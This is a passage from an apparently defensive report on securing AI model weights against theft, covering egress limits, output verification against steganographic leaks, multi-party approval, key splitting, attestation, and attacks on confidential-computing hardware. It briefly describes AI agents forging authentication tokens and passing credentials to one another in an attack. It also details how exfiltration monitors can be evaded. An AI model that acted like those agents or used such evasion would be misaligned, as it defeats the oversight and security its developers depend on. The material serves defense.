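An egress limit is meant to make stealing the weights take at least days, which it can do only if it applies to the whole fleet of servers. A theft lasting days or weeks gives a response team time to act, and one lasting months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having. Limiting each server separately is not enough if an attacker controls many of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, and the theft ends before anyone can intervene.

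RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore limits the total data that can leave a protected installation across all its connections. RAND suggests a hardware-enforced limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, but says the right figure needs more research. Twenty installations with separate 5 percent limits could still release the equivalent of the whole model in a year, so a company has to divide one allowance among all the installations that hold the same weights.

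The cap limits how much access a developer can sell. Five percent of 2 TB is 100 GB, which over a year comes to about 3.2 KB a second. At 4 bytes a token, that is roughly 800 tokens a second for all customers combined, less than a tenth of what the single server in the table produces. That might be enough for a research installation, particularly if it processes results before sending them out, but not for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they call for other controls where it is not.

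A laboratory also needs to test the limit. RAND recommends that software inside the protected installation continually try to copy itself to an internet address, and that people search separately for routes the software would miss.

### Smaller files and tighter limits

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) object in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time a theft takes from months to days.

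RAND anticipated part of this objection and advised laboratories to base their limits on the "effective" size of the weights, meaning the least data that would still give a thief a useful model. Models often work well with 4 bits for each weight, which would reduce a 2 TB model stored at 16 bits to 500 GB. RAND adds that perhaps a quarter of the weights could provide dangerous capabilities, because some models consist of many partly separate components. That would reduce the total to 125 GB, which a thief could extract at 1 MB a second in about 35 hours, compared with 23 days for the full 2 TB.

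RAND therefore recommended assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller than the actual one, and preferably smaller still. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that ten is too low. Lowering the output limit by another factor of ten is feasible where people need only small results, such as on a research server. It is much harder for public inference, where output size depends on what customers ask for. RAND warns that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous to release.

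A laboratory that cannot lower the limit can still reduce how much of the permitted traffic a thief is able to use.

### Checking that the output came from the model

An attacker who controls an inference server can send out the weights by hiding them in normal-language answers to customers, using the choice of words to carry the data to an accomplice. This technique is called steganography, and filters that look for strange text will miss it if it is done well.

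Rinberg and colleagues look for messages hidden in a model's output by running the model again. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. A second run with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same tokens. If a server changes tokens to carry a message, its output will differ from the second run.

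In one scheme, a gateway outside the inference server logs each prompt, response and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model. This takes less computing time than generating the text did, because the full response already exists and the server can process all its tokens in parallel. The security team investigates large differences between the repeated calculation and the logged response.

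Honest servers do not always produce identical outputs either, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token with the recorded seed, and flag tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only within the small variation that honest servers also show.

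They tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the channel's information capacity, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. That slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB of data a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the same factor held for the thousand servers in the table above, the theft would take about 116 days instead of 14 hours. Nobody has shown that it holds for a frontier model, and compression would shorten this time as well.

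The result also assumes that the verification server and the logs are trustworthy, that the attacker cannot predict which responses the server will check, and that every outgoing response belongs to a recorded prompt. It further assumes that the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as stealing a disk or hiding a signal in the timing of responses. Because the verification server needs a copy of the model, the laboratory has one more copy to protect.

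False alarms turned out to be a practical problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried a rule that raised an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. It raised alarms on nearly all ordinary traffic. (The 2025 paper had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this was one way of applying it. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.) The reason is partly the sheer number of tokens. If one honest token in 10,000 triggered an alarm, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50,000 tokens would be

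1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

Their replacement judges whole responses and collects evidence slowly. It first measures how often trusted, ordinary responses contain a given kind of mismatch, and sets q as a cautious upper estimate of that rate. For each new response, A is 1 if the mismatch occurs and 0 if it does not. The evidence M starts at 1, and after each response the monitor multiplies it by

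1 + λ(A − q),

where λ is a weight of zero or more that the monitor fixes before looking at the response. On honest traffic A averages no more than q, so the factor averages no more than 1 and M has no tendency to grow. A persistent leak produces more mismatches than q allows, and M rises. The alarm sounds at 200. The chance that honest traffic ever reaches that level is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Adding another 0.5 percent for the possibility that q is too low gives a limit of 1 percent. The full monitor averages several such counts, some of which respond only to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain.

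This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software remain similar to those used to set q. In tests on four models, the new monitor raised no false alarms and caught every simulated attack in which the attacker did not know the seed. It missed some slower leaks by attackers who knew the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that verification "can limit the exfiltration channel but cannot remove it", because a server has to answer its customers. The remaining leak may be too slow to extract terabytes of weights but fast enough to extract a short secret such as an encryption key, so output checks cannot protect such secrets.

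### The cost to research

These restrictions most hinder people who study how models work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research does not fit any of its three designs because it gives users full access to the weights. A laboratory that adopts SL3 has to rebuild those tools, move their users to isolated rooms, or give up some of the work.

Output limits also affect research that doesn't require a copy of the weights. Interpretability researchers often record activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing text. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer for each token. A full record takes 2 MB per token. A monthly quota of 1 GB would cover 500 tokens, about a page of text, and at 400 KB an hour, exporting the record of a single token would take five hours. Researchers therefore have to analyze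 the activations where the weights are stored and export only a summary. RAND expects laboratories to need new tools to reduce the data such work exports and to stop people from using up their quotas by accident.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also slow research inside an enclave. A researcher exploring a model typically runs a line of code, looks at the result and decides what to try next. The draft prohibits interactive coding inside an enclave, so she would have to send each new program through testing and signing before running it. She could work faster in the outer network, but only on models that do not need an enclave's protection.

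One suggestion for saving bandwidth is to remove a model's reasoning text before its answer leaves the enclave. But anyone who needs to read the reasoning, including staff checking the model for signs of misbehaviour, would then have to use software approved to run inside the enclave.

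## Approval by more than one party

Some work cannot be done through a narrow interface, such as copying the full weights to a new data centre or changing the interface software. For this work, a laboratory can use multi-party approval, a rule that a request succeeds only if two or more separate parties agree. An attacker who steals one employee's credential or recruits one employee then still needs approval from at least one other party.

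The parties must agree to the same request before it takes effect. Separation of duties instead gives different steps of a job to different people, who each act alone. For example, one accountant enters a supplier's bill and another pays it. Multi-factor authentication requires several proofs of identity from one person, so an attacker still has only one person to deceive. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Uber, where an attacker used deception both to obtain credentials and to get past an authentication app. Review after the fact can identify who took the weights, but it cannot prevent the theft.

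### Nuclear weapons and bank vaults

The best-known version of the rule protects nuclear weapons. In a RAND memorandum, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons. He later recalled that American weapons had no such locks until 1957, and that a lone airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. In the same passage, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he says his study also recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the "two-man rule" to the late 1950s.

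In American missile silos, two people have to turn two keys within a short interval, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. Many banks use a variant of this rule for large sums of money and valuables, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. A typical arrangement is a vault with two combinations, each known to a different employee.

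The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) shows how much more the rule involves than a second person in the room. It requires commanders to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each must have passed a reliability screening, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". A violation occurs whenever a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. (The test for an agent that holds a credential to delete databases used the same logic.)

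The U.S. Air Force combines the two-person concept with other controls. Its instruction also requires tamper-evident seals, which reveal interference afterward, and separates duties by having one group store the seals and another install them. Air Force doctrine lists the two-person concept alongside coded locks and personnel monitoring.

Someone who approves a request on a screen usually cannot see what the requester does next, whereas two people working on a warhead can watch each other. The computer system therefore has to limit the requester to the actions described in the request that the approver read.

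### A request for the weights

Suppose an engineer has to copy a model to a new data centre. She logs in with a physical security key and files a request that names the model, the destination, the number of copies and the reason. The system sends it to an approver who had no part in writing it and does not report to her. The approver logs in separately, reads the request and approves or refuses it. On approval, the system issues a credential for this one operation that expires after, say, four hours. A log records the request, both identities, the decision and whatever the engineer does with the credential. Anthropic's two-party rule for its weights works in much the same way.

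The stated reason gives the approver something to check. A reason like "maintenance" is hard to verify, but an approver can look up whether a named data centre is due to open that week. Investigators can later compare the reason with what the engineer did.

The credential has to match the request exactly. If the approver agrees to one copy for one data centre but the credential allows any number of copies to any address, the engineer can make copies the approver never reviewed. The same problem arises if the engineer can edit the request after approval. Each approval should therefore apply to a fixed version of the request, and any change should require a new approval.

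The approval rule also has to cover the software that enforces it. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, including the code of the weights interface. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement by using a "force submit" feature, opening the files directly or exploiting a flaw. The list of approvers needs the same protection, because an administrator who can add approvers without anyone else's consent could add a second account of her own and use it to approve her own requests.

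Indirect access is easy to overlook. An employee who isn't allowed to read the weights but can install a new program on the server that holds them can write one that reads them. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system that checks code and settings before they run on the company's production machines, so that an employee acting alone cannot reach user data "directly or indirectly" without authorization. Google says this limit works whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of their account or received access by mistake.

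A laboratory can also reduce the number of requests that need a human decision. Google aims to remove people's direct access to production systems and have them work through tools that make predictable changes. It says this requires extensive automation and "resilient multi-party approval systems". Approvers then handle only the unusual requests and have more time to read them.

### Dividing a key

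In the system described so far, a program checks for approval, and anyone who takes over the program can skip the check. Skipping it is harder if the laboratory encrypts the weights and divides control of the key so that no one can use the key alone. For critical operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues accept either this "split-knowledge" method or an approval workflow.

Giving each of two people half of a key is a poor way to divide it. An early lock for American nuclear weapons used a four-digit code, and each of two custodians knew two of the digits. A dishonest custodian would have had only 100 combinations to try instead of 10,000.

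Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this weakness. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The laboratory picks a random number, here 3, and uses the two numbers to define a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each custodian receives the value of f at one point:

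f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 → 2, f(3) = 16 → 5.

The shares are 10, 2 and 5. Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can recover the key, which is the line's value at x = 0. Custodians 1 and 2 find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the share at x = 1 to get the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs also recover 7.

One custodian alone learns nothing about the key. For each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that key and the custodian's point, and the laboratory was equally likely to have picked any of those lines. Real keys are much larger, often more than 70 digits long, but the same reasoning applies.

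A 2-of-3 scheme can also survive the loss of one share. If each custodian independently had a 5 percent chance of losing their share, the chance of the key becoming unrecoverable would be 9.75 percent if it required both of two shares, and 0.7 percent if it required any two of three.

The key is vulnerable when the custodians use it, because they have to combine two shares on one machine, which then holds the whole key. An attacker who controls that machine can copy the key and use it from then on without the custodians.

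Threshold signing is safer because no machine ever assembles the key. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check but that requires a secret key to produce. Each custodian's device calculates part of the signature from its own share of the key, and a computer combines the parts. The weight store releases a file only if the request has a valid signature.

The numbers above can illustrate how this works. Imagine that signing the message 4 meant multiplying it by the key, so that the correct signature is 7 × 4 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. For custodians 1 and 2, the key equals twice the first share minus the second, because 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. They can do the multiplication separately:

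custodian 1: 2 × 10 × 4 = 80 → 3
custodian 2: −2 × 4 = −8 → 3

The parts add up to 6, the correct signature, and nobody had to calculate 7. Plain multiplication would be insecure, since anyone could divide the signature by the message to get the key. Real schemes use operations that are practically impossible to reverse. The custodians' devices can also generate their shares jointly, so the whole key does not exist even at the start.

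An attacker who tricks two custodians into signing a bad request gets what that request permits, but not the key. The signature proves only that two key shares were used, not that two people understood the request. It also does not protect weights that an inference server has already decrypted.

### How much a second approver buys

The benefit of a second approver depends heavily on how many people are eligible. Suppose that n people are on the roster and that an attacker compromises each of them with probability p over some period, independently of the others. If any one of them can release the weights alone, the attacker succeeds with probability

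1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If two have to agree, the attacker needs at least two of them, and the probability falls to

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table uses p = 0.02, an invented figure. Its last column adds a 1 percent chance that one event, such as the failure of a shared login system, gives the attacker every account at once.

| People on the roster | One can act alone | Two must agree | Two must agree, with the shared failure |
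|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% | 60% |

In this model, requiring a second approver cuts the risk by a factor of 25 on a roster of five, but by less than a third on a roster of 100. Requiring two approvals from a roster of 100 is riskier than requiring one from a roster of 20. RAND's SL3 limits the number of people who can copy the weights to 20. Requiring two approvals from a roster of that size carries about the same risk as letting any one of three people act alone (5.9 percent). A laboratory that adds a second approver but lets the roster grow may therefore gain nothing.

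No choice of approvers can reduce the total risk below the 1 percent chance of a shared failure. With five people, requiring a third approval would reduce the risk from independent compromises to less than 0.01 percent, but the total would still be just over 1 percent. Such failures do happen. RAND reports that the attackers in the SolarWinds breach forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI's agents did something similar on its research network. An attacker who can forge one approver's credential can probably forge the other's.

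Once the roster of approvers is small, a laboratory gains more from making them independent of each other than from adding more. It can choose them from different teams, give them different kinds of devices, and keep their approval keys on hardware that the administrator for ordinary logins cannot reset.

### Collusion and careless approval

Multi-party approval does not prevent two employees from agreeing to steal the weights together, but it makes theft riskier, since a thief has to approach a second person who may report it. NIST's control catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues quote, suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Their SL5 draft also requires at least one participant from the most heavily vetted of five groups of staff. The Air Force similarly forbids two people with only interim certification from forming a team.

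A system can go further than rotation by choosing the approver at random. If two people on a roster of five are colluding and one files a request, the other has a 1 in 4 chance of receiving it. On a roster of 20, the chance is 1 in 19. A larger roster therefore protects better against collusion, but worse against stolen accounts. The figures in the table are for an attacker who can pick the approver, so random choice also improves on them if the attacker cannot keep resubmitting the request until it reaches the right person.

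Careless approval is probably a more common failure than collusion, though the evidence is limited. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2013) reports that the Air Force punished missile launch officers twice in two years for opening the armoured door of a launch capsule while the other officer slept. In one case the officer was letting in an airman with a meal, and in the other a repair crew. Nobody was trying to misuse a weapon, and a duty roster would have shown two officers on shift both times. Two punished cases are weak evidence of how often this happened, because undetected cases leave no record.

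Code review is the closest equivalent in software, but it usually has a different purpose. Google distinguishes multi-party reviews of access, which maintain least privilege, from peer reviews, which check whether a code change is appropriate and of high quality. A reviewer looking for honest mistakes may approve a change that does what a thief intended. Neither nuclear practice nor Google's account provides a rate at which second approvers catch deliberate attacks, so the roster figures are better for comparing designs than for estimating risk.

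Even a modest rate of careless approval matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each honest approver would agree to a bad request one time in ten. An attacker with a single stolen account who asks five of them in turn succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

A refusal should therefore close the request and alert the security team, and the requester should have no say in who reviews it. Approvers should also meet the Air Force's requirement that each team member be able to recognise a wrong act, because a manager who does not know what a command does cannot check it. RAND's SL3 benchmark adds a review by security staff before any sensitive action, and RAND accepts that this may cause a significant delay. A laboratory could measure carelessness by occasionally sending approvers fake requests that they should refuse.

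### Emergencies and orders from above

People usually argue for exceptions because an emergency may require action before a second person can approve it. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety or the environment depends on an immediate response. The "break glass" access that worried RAND's experts exists for such emergencies, and an attacker may cause an emergency to get someone to use it.

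The Air Force allows its personnel to depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. It adds that "war plan exercises are not considered emergencies", so units cannot suspend the rule for practice. A laboratory can define emergencies just as narrowly. It can also keep two people on call at all hours and split the emergency credential between them, which makes the emergency procedure faster than the ordinary one while still requiring two people. Each use of the credential should alert people outside the team and lead to a review, and the access it grants should expire within hours. Anthropic plans to reduce exceptions and bypasses in its security controls.

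Much of the conflict disappears if the rule treats granting and removing access differently. In most emergencies involving weights, the urgent step is to cut off access, and one person should be able to do that alone. A mistaken shutdown interrupts service for some hours, whereas a mistaken release may be permanent. Restoring access can then require two people. Some emergencies call for more access, for example when a broken server can be repaired only by someone who can reach the weights. RAND's SL5 benchmark would let the outage continue in such a case, because it would bar staff from connecting an external device to the isolated network even to fix a critical production problem.

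An order from a superior can also defeat the rule, because the rule constrains only the people who carry out the order. In the American nuclear system, two officers have to act together in a silo or on a submarine, but Knowledge (XXG) notes that nothing checks the president's sole authority to order a launch.

A laboratory can do somewhat better by choosing approvers from outside the requester's line of management and by protecting those who refuse. Dividing the key makes a refusal harder to override, because a chief executive who dismisses a custodian for not signing still lacks the signature. The executive would have to persuade enough custodians to cooperate or have staff change what the weight store accepts, and that change should itself require two approvals. The laboratory could also give a share of the key to someone it does not employ. This would make secret misuse by its leaders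 harder, but the laboratory would then depend on an outsider in an emergency.

### Two copies of one model

Laboratories already use models as reviewers. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. A model is also an appealing choice for second approver because it is fast, always available and able to read every line of a request.

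Two copies of the same model are poor substitutes for two people. Suppose that a misleading request deceives one copy with probability 0.02. If the copies erred independently, it would deceive both with probability

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent.

But the copies have the same weights and may well receive the same text. If half of the requests that deceive one copy also deceive the other, the probability of deceiving both is 1 percent, 25 times as high as if their errors were independent. If every such request deceives both, the probability is 2 percent, and the second approval adds no protection. Random sampling may occasionally make the copies answer differently, but an attacker can look for wording that works reliably. The copies may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did when they passed credentials to one another during the Hugging Face attack.

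Using models from different developers should help, although models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. Giving the second reviewer different information probably helps more. For example, a model could read the request, a conventional program could check the destination against a fixed list, and a person could confirm the reason with the data centre.

Multi-party approval is meaningful only if a different principal controls each approval. Two agents that judge a request independently are not two parties if they act for the same principal. For example, if one engineer runs both the agent that requests the weights and the agent that approves the request, an attacker who takes over her account can instruct both.

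## Keys and hardware that decide where weights can run

An inference server has to load the weights every time it starts, and a large service runs many servers. People cannot review every load, so a program has to decide which machines get the weights. A laboratory can encrypt the weights and release the key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. Changes to the list of approved software then require multi-party approval, but they happen far less often than server restarts.

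### What encryption leaves to protect

Encryption scrambles the weight file so that a thief who takes a disk or a backup can't read it without the key. The laboratory then has to guard the key as strictly as it guarded the file, and the key is much easier to steal because it is typically only 32 bytes long. RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example of an output limit for researchers. At that rate, moving a 2 TB weight file would take about 570 years, while moving the key would take less than a third of a second. The thief also needs the encrypted file, but a laboratory that relies on encryption may keep that file in less protected places.

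Using a different key for each site limits what one stolen key can open. This helps less with weights than with customer records, because every copy decrypts to the same model and a thief needs to decrypt only one.

Weights are hard to protect while in use, because a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Corvex (2026), a company that sells a product for this problem, says that standard virtual machines decrypt weights in the main processor and send them unprotected to the graphics chip (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations. Software that controls the host machine can read them there. A server that answers customers around the clock keeps the weights decrypted the whole time, so encrypting the stored file does not protect them from an attacker who has taken over the server.

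### From the encrypted file to protected memory

A key management system keeps track of a laboratory's keys, who may use them and when to replace them. Commonly, a data key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. To decrypt the weights, the system sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts and returns it.

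Someone who copies the key management system's disk gets only encrypted keys. The hardware security module (HSM) offers less protection against an attacker who controls a program authorized to use it, because that program can request the data key normally. *Evidence Encoding for HSMs* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a common format for the evidence that these modules can supply to outside parties.

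The next decision is which programs may receive the data key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, an explanation by the vendor Confidential AI, describes the usual method in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines. A program presents an account identity, and a secrets broker returns the secrets that the policy allows for that identity. The broker relies on the software that manages the cluster, so an attacker who controls that software may also be able to get the keys.

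Attestation replaces the claimed identity with signed evidence from the hardware. When a protected program starts, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of its software, called a measurement, which changes if the software changes even slightly. The processor's attestation system signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and a key broker compares the measurement with the approved values. Another IETF draft proposes that a broker do this check and issue ordinary credentials, so the other programs in the system do not have to change.

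The program then decrypts the weights in protected memory. In this technique, called confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks the machine's other software, including the hypervisor that runs its virtual machines, from accessing it. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code checks on its Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor's protected environment. A weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose a model running on an NVIDIA chip.

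### One key release under the Weight Custody Manifest

A hospital might want to run a developer's private model on its own servers so that patient records stay in the building, while the developer wants the weights to work only inside approved software. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for this situation. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security that its purpose is to protect "the model from the customer".

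Siddique describes the process in Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, first sign a manifest. It identifies the weights, lists the accepted measurements and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply. A release then goes as follows:

1. The hospital's server requests a challenge, and the key broker sends a new one that works only once.
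2. The protected program creates a temporary pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and includes the public key in its evidence.
3. The processor's attestation system signs the evidence. If the policy requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
4. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, the measurement and the challenge. It also checks whether anyone has revoked the relevant approvals.
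5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts, or seals, the model key with the program's public key.
6. The program opens the sealed key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

In symbols, let c be the challenge, m the measurement, p the temporary public key and K the model key. The evidence is

E = Sign(c, m, p).

If M is the set of accepted measurements, the broker replies with

Seal(K, p), provided that m ∈ M and the other checks succeed.

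Including c prevents an attacker from reusing old evidence. Including p is meant to stop an attacker from forwarding a genuine machine's evidence and getting back a usable key, because only the program with the matching private key can open the reply.

The broker also has to fix in advance which manifest it trusts. Otherwise an attacker could write a lenient policy, sign it with their own keys and submit it along with the request.

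The program must renew its permission at set intervals or else stop serving and erase its key. Siddique cautions that a change of state in the Python code cannot prove that a real server has wiped its memory. Renewal is also less useful against a hospital that has already copied the decrypted weights.

### What the 91 tests cover

OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the specification. They cover signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, how the program handles the key afterwards, and the ancestry of derived models. All 91 passed when Siddique ran them. He also ran a small example in which the broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a modified one.

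These tests examine the protocol's logic. They use synthetic certificates instead of the manufacturers' real ones and do not check the cryptographic evidence from GPUs. The public example runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, without protected hardware or actual weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. These runs are better evidence that the design works on real machines, but they do not show how well it withstands attack.

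All this evidence comes from a company that sells such systems. Siddique calls the 91 cases a self-test, not an independent certification, and neither account cites an outside security assessment. A developer considering the manifest for valuable weights would need an outside assessment of the broker, the serving software and the exact machines it plans to use.

### What attestation proves

Valid attestation shows that a particular kind of hardware started software with a particular measurement, provided the hardware is sound and its signing key is still secret.

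A matching measurement does not show that the software is safe. If the developer approves a serving program that contains a function for exporting weights, the measurement will match and the function will work. Reviewers therefore have to check the program for leaks, as they do the interfaces described earlier, before approving its measurement. A measurement taken at startup also provides little evidence of whether an attacker exploited a flaw in the program an hour later. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation, with logs that reveal tampering.

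Attestation also does not establish that the person who started the program was entitled to start it. Suppose a thief steals a hospital administrator's login and launches the approved software on an approved server. The measurement is correct, so a broker that checks nothing else will release the key. The thief can then use the model, without necessarily obtaining the weights. The broker therefore needs a separate rule about which principals may start the program.

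Attested TLS is a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection so that a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected products including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The Weight Custody Manifest has its own method of tying evidence to a recipient, and Sardar's results are a good reason to have outsiders test it.

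### Attacks on the protected hardware

Confidential computing has a long history of being broken and repaired. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 let an attacker forge attestation, which makes them especially relevant to key release.

| Attack | What failed | Access the attacker needed | Vendors' reply |
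|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Secrecy of memory in Intel SGX, and through it attestation | A device attached to the memory | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Integrity of memory, which the attacker could read and change | A device attached to the memory | Out of scope; no software fix possible |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Secrecy of memory on newer Intel and AMD servers, and through it attestation | A device attached to the memory, plus control of the server's software | Out of scope; no mitigation planned |
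| Fabricked, 2026 | The setup of memory protection on AMD servers, and attestation | Control of the host's software and firmware only | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop, 2026 | Freshness of memory on Intel and AMD servers, and attestation on Intel TDX | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | Out of scope |

The physical attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM devices at $50 to $1,000. An attacker can install one directly, and eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* notes that an attacker can also tamper with a machine in the supply chain.

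WireTap and TEE.fail exploited deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result. Researchers could match repeated patterns to known values and recover secrets without breaking the cipher. WireTap worked on older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

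Researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had fully trusted status, which let them sign false evidence for any machine. They also presented NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran programs on an unprotected GPU while passing the check. Because the signature would be valid, a broker that followed the manifest's rules could then seal a model key to an attacker's unprotected machine. Help Net Security lists this as a sharp limit of the manifest, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved it.

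DDRop exploited a different gap, the memory encryption's inability to show whether data is current, so old data still decrypts correctly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a device they built that drops some writes to memory, so that the processor continues with out-of-date contents. They used it to forge attestation on Intel TDX. The device costs less than $200, and a simple software patch cannot fix the problem, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

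Intel and AMD responded to the physical attacks by saying that their products were never meant to stop them. Intel did not plan to issue an official vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, though it said an integrity feature on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Its position did not change after the DDR5 attack (*TEE.fail*, 2025). These replies are consistent with what the vendors had promised, but they offer little reassurance to a developer whose model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer has physical access, which the vendors' promises don't cover.

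Corvex's product combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA's confidential computing, two of the systems whose attestation Chuang and colleagues defeated. In March 2026, about five months after the disclosure of TEE.fail, the company still described its protection as "a certainty". That claim is too strong for any machine whose operator might tamper with it.

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack by ETH Zurich researchers that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines, and that worked every time. AMD released firmware updates, but in September XCA's *Mior* (2026) broke SEV-SNP with software alone, again by interfering with how the chip routes memory traffic. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovers data from AMD's protected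 virtual machines by a different method. These findings are more serious for cloud customers than the interposer attacks, because confidential computing is meant to stop a malicious cloud host.

A broker can address software flaws by refusing machines that lack the latest updates. For physical attacks, Chuang and colleagues suggest that brokers verify a machine's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel similarly advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the operator protects the machines. An approved list of processors would stop an attacker from using a key extracted from a machine outside the list, but it would not help if a listed machine were in the attacker's own server room.

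Confidential computing is therefore most useful inside a well-guarded data centre. Guards and locks make it hard to attach an interposer, and the processor's protections make it harder for remote intruders and the centre's own administrators to read the weights.

### Hardware built to hold weights

A hardware security module can protect a key because every operation that uses the key can happen inside the device. A secure weight module would do the same for a whole model, keeping the decrypted weights inside tamper-resistant hardware. Such a module is far harder to build because it has to hold terabytes of weights and run the model at a useful speed.

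*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank areas of AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof secure weight module eighth. The ranking shows that experts want such a module, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build one at an acceptable cost.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows what it might involve. They want AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Each chip would have:

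- a separate store for keys that the host machine cannot read, and an identity key built in during manufacturing
- control over its own memory, so that the host could not override the chip's restrictions
- encrypted links to other chips, because a large model runs on many chips at once
- tamper protection around the calculating parts and the memory, which might erase the data if someone opened the device

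Even someone with full control of the host could not install unauthorized firmware on the chips. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would encrypt its results before the host could reach them. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, already does not require trusting the main processor, which would remove the dependence that made NVIDIA's attestation vulnerable to TEE.fail.

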